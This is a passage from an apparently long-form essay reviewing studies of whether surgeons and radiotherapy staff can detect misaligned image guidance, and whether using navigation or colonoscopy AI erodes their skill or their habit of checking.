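Better records might settle such a case. Video from the surgeon's camera would show what anatomy was visible, and a log of the navigation display would show where the system placed the instrument at the same moment. A later scan might show where the injury was. With all three, an investigator could estimate how wrong the guide had been and ask other surgeons to judge the video without telling them the outcome. If most of them recognised the danger from the camera view alone, that would be good evidence that the guide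 had led the surgeon to disregard visible warning signs.

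## Can people see that a guide is misaligned?

An overseer may miss a registration error because they never looked at the evidence of it, or because they looked carefully and couldn't see it. Reminding people to check helps only in the first case. If a 3 mm misalignment looks almost the same as a good alignment, a surgeon may well miss it even after checking ten times, and that miss wouldn't count as automation bias.

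Accident reports rarely reveal whether the overseer failed to look or looked and missed the error. Experimenters can mostly rule out a failure to look by showing people an alignment and asking them to accept or reject it. The participants know that the alignment may be wrong and aren't performing an operation at the same time, so they should judge it better than they would during one.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

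The share of correct answers is a poor measure of how well people see misalignments. In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) mainly tested whether AI could help with this judgement, but they also had five people with engineering backgrounds judge alignments unaided. After weighting to match the full set of test images, these people were right 54.7% of the time. About 72% of the alignments in that set were bad, so someone who rejected every alignment without looking would have been right about 72% of the time.

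Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence, avoids this problem by using two rates. The hit rate is the share of bad alignments a person rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound alignments they reject. Someone who rejects everything scores 100% on both, which shows that they aren't telling bad alignments from sound ones.

The theory assumes that each alignment gives the viewer some impression of mismatch. Even a sound one looks slightly off, because two images of a body never match perfectly, and a bad one usually looks worse. But impressions vary, so some sound alignments look worse than some bad ones. The viewer sets a threshold and rejects anything that looks worse than that. The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the average impression from a bad alignment and the average impression from a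 sound one, in standard deviations. If both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the viewer is guessing. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, a viewer is right 69% of the time if d′ is 1, 84% if it is 2 and 93% if it is 3.

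The index d′ measures how well people distinguish bad alignments from sound ones, separately from how readily they reject. Suppose one surgeon rejects 84% of bad alignments and 50% of sound ones, while another rejects 50% of bad ones and 16% of sound ones. Both have a d′ of 1, so the first catches more errors only because that surgeon is readier to reject. Warning the second surgeon to be more suspicious would make that surgeon reject more bad alignments, but also more sound ones. To catch more bad alignments without rejecting more sound ones, the surgeon needs better evidence or a better way of examining it.

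In the earlier example of the knocked reference frame, judging by eye gives a d′ of about 0.7 for a 3 mm fault (3 divided by the typical gap of 4.1 mm). Touching a good landmark raises d′ to 2.1.

A low d′ can mean that a viewer didn't look, as well as that they looked and couldn't tell. Suppose a viewer with a d′ of 3 rejects 93% of bad alignments and 7% of sound ones. If they start accepting half of all alignments without looking, those rates fall to about 47% and 3%, and d′ falls below 2, even though they can detect misalignment as well as before when they look. Researchers therefore also need to record where people look or how often they check.

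### Judging an outline on an X-ray

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have run several experiments on this question. In the first, *The impact of visualization paradigms on the detectability of spatial misalignment* (Gu, Martin-Gomez and colleagues, 2022), 12 people wore a mixed-reality headset that drew a virtual shoulder socket over a model of a patient having a shoulder replacement. Each person accepted or rejected 36 alignments. The headset drew the socket as a wireframe, a silhouette or a heatmap whose colours showed the remaining registration error.

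Participants judged 21 of 36 alignments correctly (58.33%), when guessing would get 18 right on average. Only the heatmap gave significantly better results than chance, but just one of the 12 participants liked it best, while half preferred the wireframe. Hospitals that choose a display by asking staff which one they like could easily pick the wrong one. However, the heatmap can show only the errors that the software can calculate.

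The later experiments used X-rays. In some operations on the spine or pelvis, the computer aligns a CT scan with an X-ray taken in the operating theatre. It calculates what an X-ray of the scanned bones would look like from many positions and keeps the position whose image best matches the real X-ray. The overseer then sees the calculated outline of the bones drawn over the real X-ray and has to decide whether the two fit.

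Cho, Grupp and colleagues (2023), in *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery*, showed 22 people 12 X-rays of the pelvis with three styles of drawing. One was a plain outline, another added circles around places that might not match, and the third added arrows from the outline to features that might fit it better. People did better than chance with all three styles. With a single cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable alignments, the arrows gave the highest accuracy, 65.1%. With a separate cut-off for each style, the circles did best, at 70.4%. The extra marks seem to help somewhat, but about 30% of the judgements were wrong even in the best of these results.

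### Looking in the right places

People who judge badly in these experiments may not be looking at the part of the image where the mismatch shows. Cho, Taylor and Unberath (2024), in *Misjudging the Machine*, tracked people's eyes while they judged X-ray alignments with the same three drawing styles. They counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, and gave more weight to those on areas where the calculated and real X-rays differed most. More fixations (p = 0.016) and longer fixations (p = 0.022) were associated with smaller errors of judgement. How widely people spread their gaze and how they moved it between areas made no clear difference.

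This correlation is some evidence that people do better when they examine the places that matter, but weak evidence that making them look there would help. Someone who understands the anatomy may know where to look and also judge well for other reasons. An obvious mismatch may both attract the eyes and be easy to judge. The weighting could also produce part of the correlation, because a badly misaligned image contains more mismatch and might score higher for the same eye movements.

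The sample was also small. Cho and colleagues recruited 22 people with a background in medical imaging or image processing, but had to leave out 12 because the eye tracker failed, often due to glasses or changes in position. The paper's peer reviewers worried that losing so many people could have biased the results.

Even if the relationship were entirely causal, the extra fixations produced by the circles would reduce the error of judgement by only about 0.01. The circles raised the weighted fixation count by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the plain outline, and the statistical model links a rise of 1 on that scale to a fall of 0.219 in the error. A large reduction in error would require a much bigger change in where people look.

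### Twice the clicks in a mock operating room

Volunteers might not try as hard in an office as they would with a patient on the table. *Feeling the Stakes* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more realistic setting changes how people check. Twenty-one volunteers from a university practised on six X-ray alignments in an office, then judged six more either in the office or in a mock operating room. The task simulated an operation in which a surgeon has to place a needle accurately in a vertebra. When someone in the mock operating room accepted an alignment, a robot arm moved a needle towards a draped model of a patient, while people in the office just saw a message on the screen.

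The researchers excluded three people whose answers about the setting didn't match the room they had been in, which left nine in each group. These were the results for the six main cases:

| Measure | Mock operating room | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Average clicks | 11.02 | 5.45 |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.48 | 3.33 |
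| Felt impact of decisions (out of 5) | 4.33 | 3.00 |

Participants clicked a button to see the outline over the X-ray, so clicks are a reasonable measure of how much they checked. Those in the mock operating room clicked about twice as often (p = 0.022). They also felt their decisions mattered more, and their workload rose more between the practice cases and the main ones. But they were no more confident, and the differences in accuracy, sensitivity and specificity could easily be due to chance.

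The group averages give a d′ of about 1.3 in the mock operating room and 1.1 in the office. The paper doesn't specify whether "sensitivity" means the share of bad alignments that people rejected or the share of good ones that they accepted. The d′ is the same either way, but the definition affects how cautious people appear. If sensitivity refers to rejecting bad alignments, people in the mock operating room were somewhat more inclined to reject alignments, as one might expect when more seems to be at stake. Under the other definition, they were more inclined to accept them.

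Cho and colleagues suggest that accuracy hardly changed because the task is so difficult. Eighteen people are too few to show that extra checking is useless. Given how much individual scores varied, the true effect of the mock operating room could plausibly be anything from a loss of 14 percentage points to a gain of 20. The true effect would have had to be about 23 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

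If each look gave the viewer independent evidence, doubling the number of looks would multiply d′ by √2. The office group's d′ would rise from 1.1 to 1.6, and its accuracy with a balanced threshold from about 71% to 79%. The true gain is probably smaller, because a second look at the same outline on the same X-ray repeats most of the first look's uncertainty. Detecting even the 8-point gain would take roughly 80 people per group, so the observed gain of 3 points is compatible both with extra looks not helping at all and with each look giving independent evidence.

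These results don't show how well surgeons would spot a misaligned guide. The volunteers' average age was 24, and the researchers recommend testing experts. A spine surgeon has seen thousands of vertebrae and might recognise a bad fit that a student would miss, but running the operation might leave the surgeon less attention for checking the guide.

### Radiotherapy staff do better

Radiotherapy staff make similar judgements every day. They aim the beam by aligning the planning scan with another scan or with X-rays of the patient on the treatment table. *Proof‐of‐concept study of artificial intelligence‐assisted review of CBCT image guidance* (2023) describes how therapists review every alignment during treatment, physicians approve the images daily, and physicists typically do some checking each week. It also warns that the growing workload could tire the reviewers and let errors through.

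Fitzpatrick, Hill and colleagues (1998), in *Visual assessment of the accuracy of retrospective registration*, compared three ways of checking by eye whether CT and MRI scans of the brain were aligned. According to a later summary by Veninga, Huisman and colleagues (2004), in *Clinical validation of the normalized mutual information method for registration*, none of the three reliably revealed an error of 1 mm, but all performed well for errors of 2 mm or more. "Well" meant that an observer shown one good and one bad alignment would pick out the bad one more than 80% of the time. That is a d′ of at least 1.2, about what the students in the mock operating room achieved. So the two fields' findings differ partly because their researchers have different standards for good performance.

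Veninga and colleagues got much better results with a fixed procedure in which the observer looks for sideways, front-to-back and vertical shifts, and then for rotation around each of the three axes. Each step uses particular slices and landmarks. To check for rotation around the vertical axis, for example, the observer compares the front and back attachments of the falx, the membrane between the two halves of the brain. After a short learning period, an inexperienced person could complete the procedure in 5 to 10 minutes.

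To test the procedure, the researchers made 36 altered versions of good alignments from two patients, with 24 shifts and 17 rotations of up to 5 mm or 5°. A radiation oncologist who didn't know what they had changed caught all 24 shifts and 16 of the 17 rotations, missing only a rotation of 1°. He also reported errors in 28 of the 175 judgements where there were none. The combined d′ is about 3.

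Of these 28 false positives, 24 were for supposed errors of only 1 mm or 1°. More than half concerned rotation around a single axis, for which the scans offered few good landmarks. The original alignments may also have contained a slight rotation, in which case some of the "false" positives were correct. If a department ignored any reported error below 2 mm or 2°, only four would remain. But each alignment requires six judgements, so even at this low rate staff would question about 13% of sound alignments, if the mistakes are independent.

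The main weakness is that the only observer was Veninga, who had helped to develop the procedure. He also saw the same two patients' scans repeatedly, although he spread the work over about 20 sessions in three months. The results show what a practised, motivated person can do, and other people might not match them.

In *Evaluation of a new software prototype for frameless radiosurgery of arteriovenous malformations* (2019), Schmidhalter, Henzen and colleagues tested more people on a task closer to the Johns Hopkins one. Three physicists and three physicians each judged 180 alignments of X-rays with CT scans of the head. The researchers had left 72 of these unchanged and shifted or rotated the rest by 0.5, 1 or 2 mm or degrees. The six caught nearly all the 2 mm and 2° errors but misjudged about a third of the unchanged alignments.

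The false-alarm rate was about 60% for one patient and 25% and 20% for the other two. The first patient's images may have been harder to read, or the physician who made the original alignment may have got it slightly wrong, in which case some of the users were right to complain. If "nearly all" means 95%, the d′ for the 2 mm errors is about 2.

### Why the results differ

The table below puts the rates on one scale, d′. The values are rough because they come from group figures, and the row for the mock operating room holds only if sensitivity refers to bad alignments. Veninga's rates are for each possible shift or rotation, while the others are for whole alignments.

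| Experiment | Errors to detect | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, mock operating room | Varied | 70% | 23% | 1.3 |
| Schmidhalter and colleagues | 2 mm or 2° | Nearly all | About 33% | About 2 |
| Veninga and colleagues | Up to 5 mm or 5° | 98% | 16% | 3.0 |

The type of image explains some of the difference. In the easiest case, Li, Xie and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of 3D volumetric image registration*, coloured two copies of the same CT scan red and green, so that they looked yellow wherever they matched. Eight clinical staff spotted every shift of 0.16 mm and every rotation of 0.2°. They caught 80% of errors half that size and correctly judged 94% of the aligned images. They probably did so well because both images were copies of one scan, so any difference between them had to come from misalignment. An X-ray and a CT scan look different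 even when perfectly aligned, so the viewer has to decide which differences come from misalignment.

Image type can't be the whole explanation, because Schmidhalter's users also compared X-rays with CT. But the software they used shows front and side views, whereas Cho and colleagues used a single view in their eye-tracking experiment. A single X-ray gives very little information about depth. If the X-ray source is a metre away and a bone 10 cm wide moves 2 mm towards it, the bone's image grows by only about 0.2%. In a side view, the same movement would appear as a 2 mm shift.

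*Per-Irradiation Monitoring by kV-2D Acquisitions in Stereotactic Treatment* (2024) shows how much people's ability to see a shift depends on its direction. Eighteen participants looked at single X-rays of a model patient and decided whether it had moved enough to justify stopping treatment for a full scan. They detected every shift of 1.5 mm or more at right angles to the viewing direction, but failed to detect shifts along it, where trying harder wouldn't have helped.

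The same experiment suggests that long inspection isn't always necessary. Participants took an average of 3 seconds per decision, yet the experts caught 92.6% of 1 mm shifts and all the 2 mm ones. Less experienced staff caught 69.6% and 88%. Both groups raised false alarms in 22% of cases with no shift, so the experts weren't just more inclined to report one. The experts' d′ for a 1 mm shift was about 2.2, compared with 1.3 for their less experienced colleagues, who did about as well as the Johns Hopkins volunteers. Experience on this exact task therefore seems to help a lot.

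Time probably matters more when the viewer has a procedure to follow. Veninga's observer could look through the whole head slice by slice, and each step of his procedure specified which landmarks to compare. Schmidhalter's users could blend the two images or slide a window across them, but participants in the Johns Hopkins eye-tracking experiment couldn't zoom or move the picture. An extra five minutes with a fixed outline might add little, but a viewer with a procedure can use that time to make six specific comparisons, each checking something different.

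The kind of error may matter as much as its size. The radiotherapy researchers took a good alignment and deliberately shifted it, usually in one direction. In their 2023 experiment, Cho and colleagues instead drew errors from an estimate of which positions were plausible given the images. These errors are more realistic and harder to spot, because the mistakes that remain after a computer has searched for the best match tend to look reasonable. Tests with arbitrary shifts may therefore exaggerate how often people would catch a computer's real mistakes.

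The results also depend on the exact question asked. Veninga's observer had to say whether an alignment was off at all. In the experiment with five engineers, the correct answer was to accept an alignment with an average error of 1.9 mm and reject one with 2.1 mm. Nobody could do that reliably by eye, so some of the wrong answers reflect the researchers' choice of cutoff.

Large errors are usually easier to see, but not always. Neighbouring vertebrae in the chest look so alike that staff can align a patient to the wrong one, as *Prevention of gross setup errors in radiotherapy* (2013) warns. The picture may then fit well everywhere the viewer looks, even though it is off by a whole vertebra. Counting vertebrae from a recognisable one would reveal this mistake, but studying the edges more closely would not.

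When software bends one scan to fit another, two alignments can look identical yet match up the anatomy in completely different ways, according to *Dose accumulation for MR-guided adaptive radiotherapy*, a 2023 review. If the software stretches a smooth grey patch of tissue in the wrong place but the patch's outline still fits, nothing in the image shows that points inside it have moved. The review considers visual inspection necessary but not sufficient, which seems right.

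Nobody has varied all these factors in one experiment, so how much each contributes is unknown. A useful test would show the Johns Hopkins images to radiotherapy staff and give some of them a second view and a fixed procedure. The existing numbers don't support even a guess, but they do rule out the simple claim that people can't see misalignment. Practised people can see errors of about 2 mm in the head when the images contain the evidence and they know where to look.

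### Why most doubts turn out to be wrong

Even an overseer who can see many misalignments will usually be wrong when they suspect one, because most alignments are sound. Suppose a surgeon or technician judges 1,000 alignments, of which 50 are wrong. They reject 70% of the wrong ones and 20% of the sound ones, close to the rates of the volunteers in the mock operating room. They would then reject 35 wrong alignments and 190 sound ones.

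| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad alignments | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Sound alignments | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

The overseer catches 35 errors and raises 190 false alarms, so 16% of their doubts are justified. If just 10 alignments in 1,000 were wrong, that share would be about 3%.

This problem is hard to see in experiments because they contain so many errors. Schmidhalter's team altered 60% of their alignments. An overseer with the same ability to see misalignment and the same threshold for rejecting it, judging 1,000 cases with that error rate, would reject 420 bad alignments and 80 sound ones, so 84% of the rejections would be correct. Participants who realise that errors are common also have good reason to reject more readily than they would at work.

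Doubts are still worth following up when only 16% of them are right. If a one-minute landmark check could settle each doubt, the overseer would find 35 bad alignments in 225 minutes, or less than seven minutes for each. Better evidence would also make the doubts more reliable. With a d′ of 3, an overseer could catch the same 35 errors with only about six false alarms.

The person doing the checking experiences this differently. For every real error they catch, they stop the operation and irritate their colleagues more than five times only to find nothing wrong. They may never hear about the 15 errors they missed, because many cause no obvious harm and others get blamed on something else. They therefore learn, correctly, that their doubts are usually mistaken, but they also wrongly conclude that ignoring those doubts is safe.

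An overseer who learns this lesson will wait for a more obvious mismatch before speaking up. Suppose they raise their threshold until they reject only 5% of sound alignments. False alarms fall from 190 to about 48, which looks like better judgement. But with the same d′, they catch about 20 errors instead of 35, and their misses double to about 30.

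## What long use does to skill and checking

An overseer who has dealt with many false alarms may object less readily but still see a misalignment as well as ever. People who worry about automation often fear something worse, which is that years of guidance erode the overseer's ability. Suppose a surgeon who has used navigation for ten years misses a slipped display. "Erosion" could mean any of four things:

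1. The surgeon takes in less of the anatomy whenever the guide is on.
2. The surgeon trained with the guide and never learned to find the way without it.
3. The surgeon once had the skill and lost it through disuse.
4. The surgeon still has the skill but has stopped checking.

These claims need different evidence.

| Claim | Whom to study | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Less awareness during the task | The same people with and without the guide | What they know about the situation when someone interrupts them |
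| Skill never acquired | Beginners assigned at random to learn with or without the guide | Performance without the guide after training |
| Skill lost | Experts who adopt the guide, and similar experts who don't | Performance without the guide, before adoption and long afterwards |
| Declining habit of checking | Regular users of a guide that stays equally reliable | How often they check, month by month |

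To test the second and third claims, researchers have to remove the guidance, because a surgeon who follows a wrong display into a nerve shows automation bias but might still operate well with the display switched off. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* that the critical test of training with AI is whether performance persists after the guidance is removed.

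### Awareness while the machine guards the boundary

Navigated control stops the drill at a planned boundary. Luz, Manzey and colleagues (2011), in *Auswirkungen von Navigated-Control (NC) Systemen auf die Leistung*, tested this on a simulated mastoidectomy, an operation to remove infected bone behind the ear. The surgeon has to drill close to the facial nerve, the membrane around the brain and a large vein called the sigmoid sinus.

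Fourteen medical students and newly qualified doctors, none of whom had done the operation before, practised twice on an artificial skull. They then operated once with the system and once without it, and half used the system first. The skulls for these two operations had the vein in an unusual position, and sensors recorded any injuries.

Three of the 14 injured the vein when they worked without the system, and nobody injured anything with it. That difference alone is weak evidence, because if the system had no effect, all three injuries would still fall in the same condition one time in four. But a senior surgeon who rated the drilled bone without knowing which method had been used also judged complications less likely after the assisted operations (p = 0.02), so the protection is probably real. The protection depends on the boundary being in the right place, and the experiment didn't include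 a displaced one.

The assisted operations took 100 minutes on average, compared with 64 without the system. The drill often stopped for reasons unrelated to the anatomy, such as something blocking the camera's view, and participants had to look up from the microscope to find out why. They rated their frustration at 15 out of 20 with the system and 6.4 without it. With the system, they also took slightly longer to respond to an occasional tone, which suggests they had less attention to spare. But their heart rates rose less, which Luz and colleagues attribute to the lower risk of injuring the patient.

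To measure situation awareness, the researchers interrupted each operation partway through and asked questions. Participants did about equally well with and without the system at judging the drill's relative distance from nearby structures, remembering which steps they had completed, and estimating how long the rest would take. The one difference was on three questions about the particular "patient's" anatomy, of which participants answered an average of 1.64 correctly without the system and 1.0 with it. That difference was significant only on a one-sided test.

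Luz, Mueller and colleagues (2010), in an earlier paper on the same experiment, break this result down by question:

| Question | Correct without the system | Correct with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the sigmoid sinus | 12 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Position of the membrane around the brain | 5 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amount of air in the bone | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

They also suggest that participants simply couldn't tell where they were, because the system kept them from reaching the vein or the membrane. If so, participants hadn't stopped paying attention, and training them to concentrate harder wouldn't help. The restriction would still matter for oversight, because a surgeon who never exposes the vein can't use it to check whether the boundary is right.

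Luz and colleagues also describe a follow-up with seven experienced ear, nose and throat surgeons. The surgeons took 34 minutes with the system and 23 without it, so experience evidently didn't remove the delay. They again felt a greater workload but showed less physical strain. The paper doesn't report these surgeons' awareness, so it's unclear from this follow-up whether experts also know less about the anatomy when the machine protects it.

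These findings shouldn't be extended to ordinary navigation displays. In their literature review *Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance*, Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2017) concluded that systems which only provide information help surgeons orient themselves, and seem to shorten operations and reduce workload. Systems that intervene also seem to make surgery safer, but can lengthen it and increase workload.

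### Learning with a guide

Beginners might be more vulnerable than experts, since a machine that prevents every mistake could also prevent them from learning. The same research group tested this by randomly assigning 21 medical students to learn the ear operation with or without navigated control. All of them first operated without the system. Ten then practised five times without it and eleven five times with it, and then everyone operated without it again.

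Both groups improved, and the researchers found no significant harm from learning with the machine. Three students injured something in the first operation, and none did in the last. After training, students were faster, reported less workload and correctly answered an average of 2.0 of the three questions about the anatomy in front of them, up from 1.1. Their estimates of the time remaining were off by 2 minutes instead of 11. These gains did not differ significantly between the groups.

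This is reassuring, but 21 students are too few to rule out an effect. Groups of this size give a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, at least about 1.3 standard deviations. Even if one in five students trained with the system would go on to injure something, there would be a 9% chance of seeing no injuries among eleven. The quality ratings also leave some doubt. The unaided group scored better overall, and the difference in improvement between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

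Navigated control may also do less harm to skill and checking than other kinds of guidance. It only blocks some wrong moves and doesn't tell the student where to go, and the researchers suggest it may work like training wheels. The students could see the bone directly and compare it with the display, which is harder in keyhole surgery. They also received feedback after each practice operation, through a comparison with a model drilled to a high standard. The system kept stopping for no good reason, which I think gave them little temptation to depend on it.

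Nelson, Kas and colleagues, in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistants* (2025), compared two kinds of help directly. Twenty-four novices used a mouse and keyboard to steer a virtual camera on a long rod until it showed a target inside a box. The camera pointed 45 degrees away from the rod, and rotating the rod changed which way "up" was on the screen, much as it does in keyhole surgery. Eight people had no help. Eight had a second picture of the whole workspace from outside, and eight had a guide that showed which movements to make next. Both aids contained deliberate errors. (Neither was a real AI system, since the computer already knew where everything was.)

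After four weekly training sessions, everyone did a fifth without help. One measure was the length of the camera's path relative to the ideal path:

- People who had trained with the outside view took a path 1.57 times the ideal length.
- People who had trained with step-by-step directions took one 2.75 times the ideal length.

This difference was significant, but most of the others weren't. The group with directions also did worse than the group that had never had help, though not significantly. Nelson and colleagues call the work a pilot study and plan a larger one. They used four measures over five sessions, so one or two significant differences could easily be due to chance.

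Still, the pattern makes sense. An outside view shows learners how their movements relate to the space, which they can remember when the view disappears. Step-by-step directions let them finish the task without working that out. If a larger study confirms the pattern, training programmes will need to decide what kind of guidance to use, rather than whether to allow any.

Beginners may also learn from a guide that marks things they would have overlooked. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI that marks polyps scored better on later quality measures than those who trained conventionally. But the study used existing records and compared only six doctors, so differences between the doctors could explain the result.

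### Do experts lose the skill?

The best-known evidence of loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can draw a box around a suspected growth on the live picture, a simple form of spatial guidance. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

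Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

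Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

However, the researchers didn't assign any centres to go without AI, and something else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed up capacity, and the four centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

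On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also lower than before the AI arrived. Two explanations fit all three figures. The doctors may have become worse, with the AI making up about half of the loss. Or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, with the AI raising detection by about 3 points, as intended. Data from similar centres without AI would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, because the national suspension would have affected those centres too.

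Other details also make a simple loss of skill less convincing. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they were initially highest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change. The 734 examinations with AI come to only about 39 per doctor, on top of an initial period that the researchers excluded. It would be surprising if someone with decades of experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma that quickly, but they might well look less carefully after getting used to a machine's help. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI. Such a change of habit could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

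Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the decline "points to a genuine change in behavior". A few months later, in reply to letters about the study, they more cautiously called it hypothesis-generating and said that better research was needed to find out whether the effect was genuine.

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can rely on a machine to spot growths may practise spotting less and put more effort into other skills, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This is possible, but the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less when AI was on. They take this to mean that doctors wait for the machine's cues instead of searching systematically. But the experiment tested doctors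 while they had help, so it is evidence of the first kind of erosion and not the third.

### What happened when the AI was taken away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They analysed 5,013 examinations and counted how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The table shows their results beside the Polish ones, but only the changes along each row are comparable, because the two studies counted different things.

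| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, with three of the six getting worse and three getting better. Allowing for chance, their results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible.

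The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate afterwards was still higher than at the start, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the patients' age, sex and reasons for the examination. This result is harder to interpret because the doctors had gained well over a year of experience in the meantime. If they would have improved anyway, an unchanged rate could hide some harm. Several of them also did very few examinations in the last phase.

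Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why their results differ from the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If people become less careful when help is available only some of the time but recover when it stops altogether, both studies could be right. A hospital that shares one navigation system between several operating theatres would then have more reason to worry than one whose system had broken down for a month.

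The studies also counted different things, which could matter just as much. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so any decline must have been mostly in less serious ones, many of which are small. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it could easily have missed such a decline.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after they began using AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But many other things can change in three years, so this is modest evidence against deskilling.

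### Drivers and satellite navigation

Drivers have used satellite navigation for much longer than doctors have used AI. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments where they had to find their way unaided. Those who had used GPS more over their lifetimes tended to have worse spatial memory. When the researchers retested 13 of them three years later, spatial memory had declined more in those who had used GPS more in the meantime.

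The second finding is more useful because it comes from following the same people over time. But with 13 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to count as significant, so a published result from such a small group is likely to exaggerate the true effect. The drivers also reported their own GPS use. Dahmani and Bohbot argue that poor navigators hadn't just turned to GPS for help, because heavy users didn't report a worse sense of direction. This supports their argument, but people might still rely on GPS more as their memory gets worse, without noticing the decline.

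Even if GPS does weaken spatial memory, a driver's task differs from a surgeon's. A driver following spoken directions can arrive without ever forming a picture of the route, rather like the novices with step-by-step help, while a surgeon with a navigation screen still has to identify and handle the tissue. The two tasks are most alike when the system tells the surgeon which way to move.

### Checking a guide that almost never fails

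The fourth kind of erosion can occur without any loss of ability. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch the faults that the system occasionally missed.

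The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. People with the constant system caught only 33% of the faults it missed, while people with the changeable one caught 82%. The problem largely disappeared when volunteers had nothing to do except watch the gauges. So they could see the faults, but didn't look often enough when they had other work to do.

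Some of the systems with constant reliability caught 87.5% of faults and others only about 56%, but this made no clear difference to how well people monitored them. If people simply adjusted to how good a machine is, they would have monitored the less reliable systems more closely, because those missed almost half the faults. Constant reliability itself seems to make people settle into a routine.

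Moray and Inagaki's objection to inferring complacency from missed faults applies here too. The sampling model's evidence that monitoring became more efficient over time also fits poorly with the expectation that checking declines steadily over the years.

Experience with a very reliable guide can nevertheless give an overseer good reason to check less. Suppose a surgeon initially thinks it equally likely that registration fails badly once in 100 operations or once in 1,000. After 300 operations, all thoroughly checked and without a failure, the surgeon should be about 94% confident of the lower rate, so the optimal amount of checking falls. If a failure then occurs, the surgeon's confidence in the lower rate should drop to about 60%, and the failure rate they expect should roughly triple, from 0.16% to 0.46%.

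This helps to explain the first-failure effect, in which people tend to handle a reliable system's first failure worse than later ones. Even an ideal overseer checks least just before the first failure, and real overseers may also never have practised recognising a failure. Similarly, in the flight-simulator studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled, pilots missed far fewer unexpected events after they had met a different failure. This is one reason to stage failures in training.

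Surgeons may not learn from the first failure of a navigation system because they may not notice it. Suppose registration fails badly in 1% of operations and a surgeon notices half of these failures. A surgeon who does 100 navigated operations a year then has a 61% chance of noticing none that year. They will take this as evidence that the system is safe and may check less the following year, which makes them less likely to notice the next failure.

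No one knows whether surgeons follow this path. Some surgeons in the German survey never rechecked the system, but a single survey can't show that they used to check more. Navigation systems could record every time a surgeon touches a landmark with the pointer. A few years of these records would show whether checking declines, and whether it recovers after the surgeon notices a failure.

### What the warnings to surgeons rest on

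Several recent reviews warn that AI could deskill surgeons. Velicki and colleagues describe the erosion of manual skill in heart surgery as a plausible hazard of training, but say nobody has established that AI causes it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, and lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations for that study's result.

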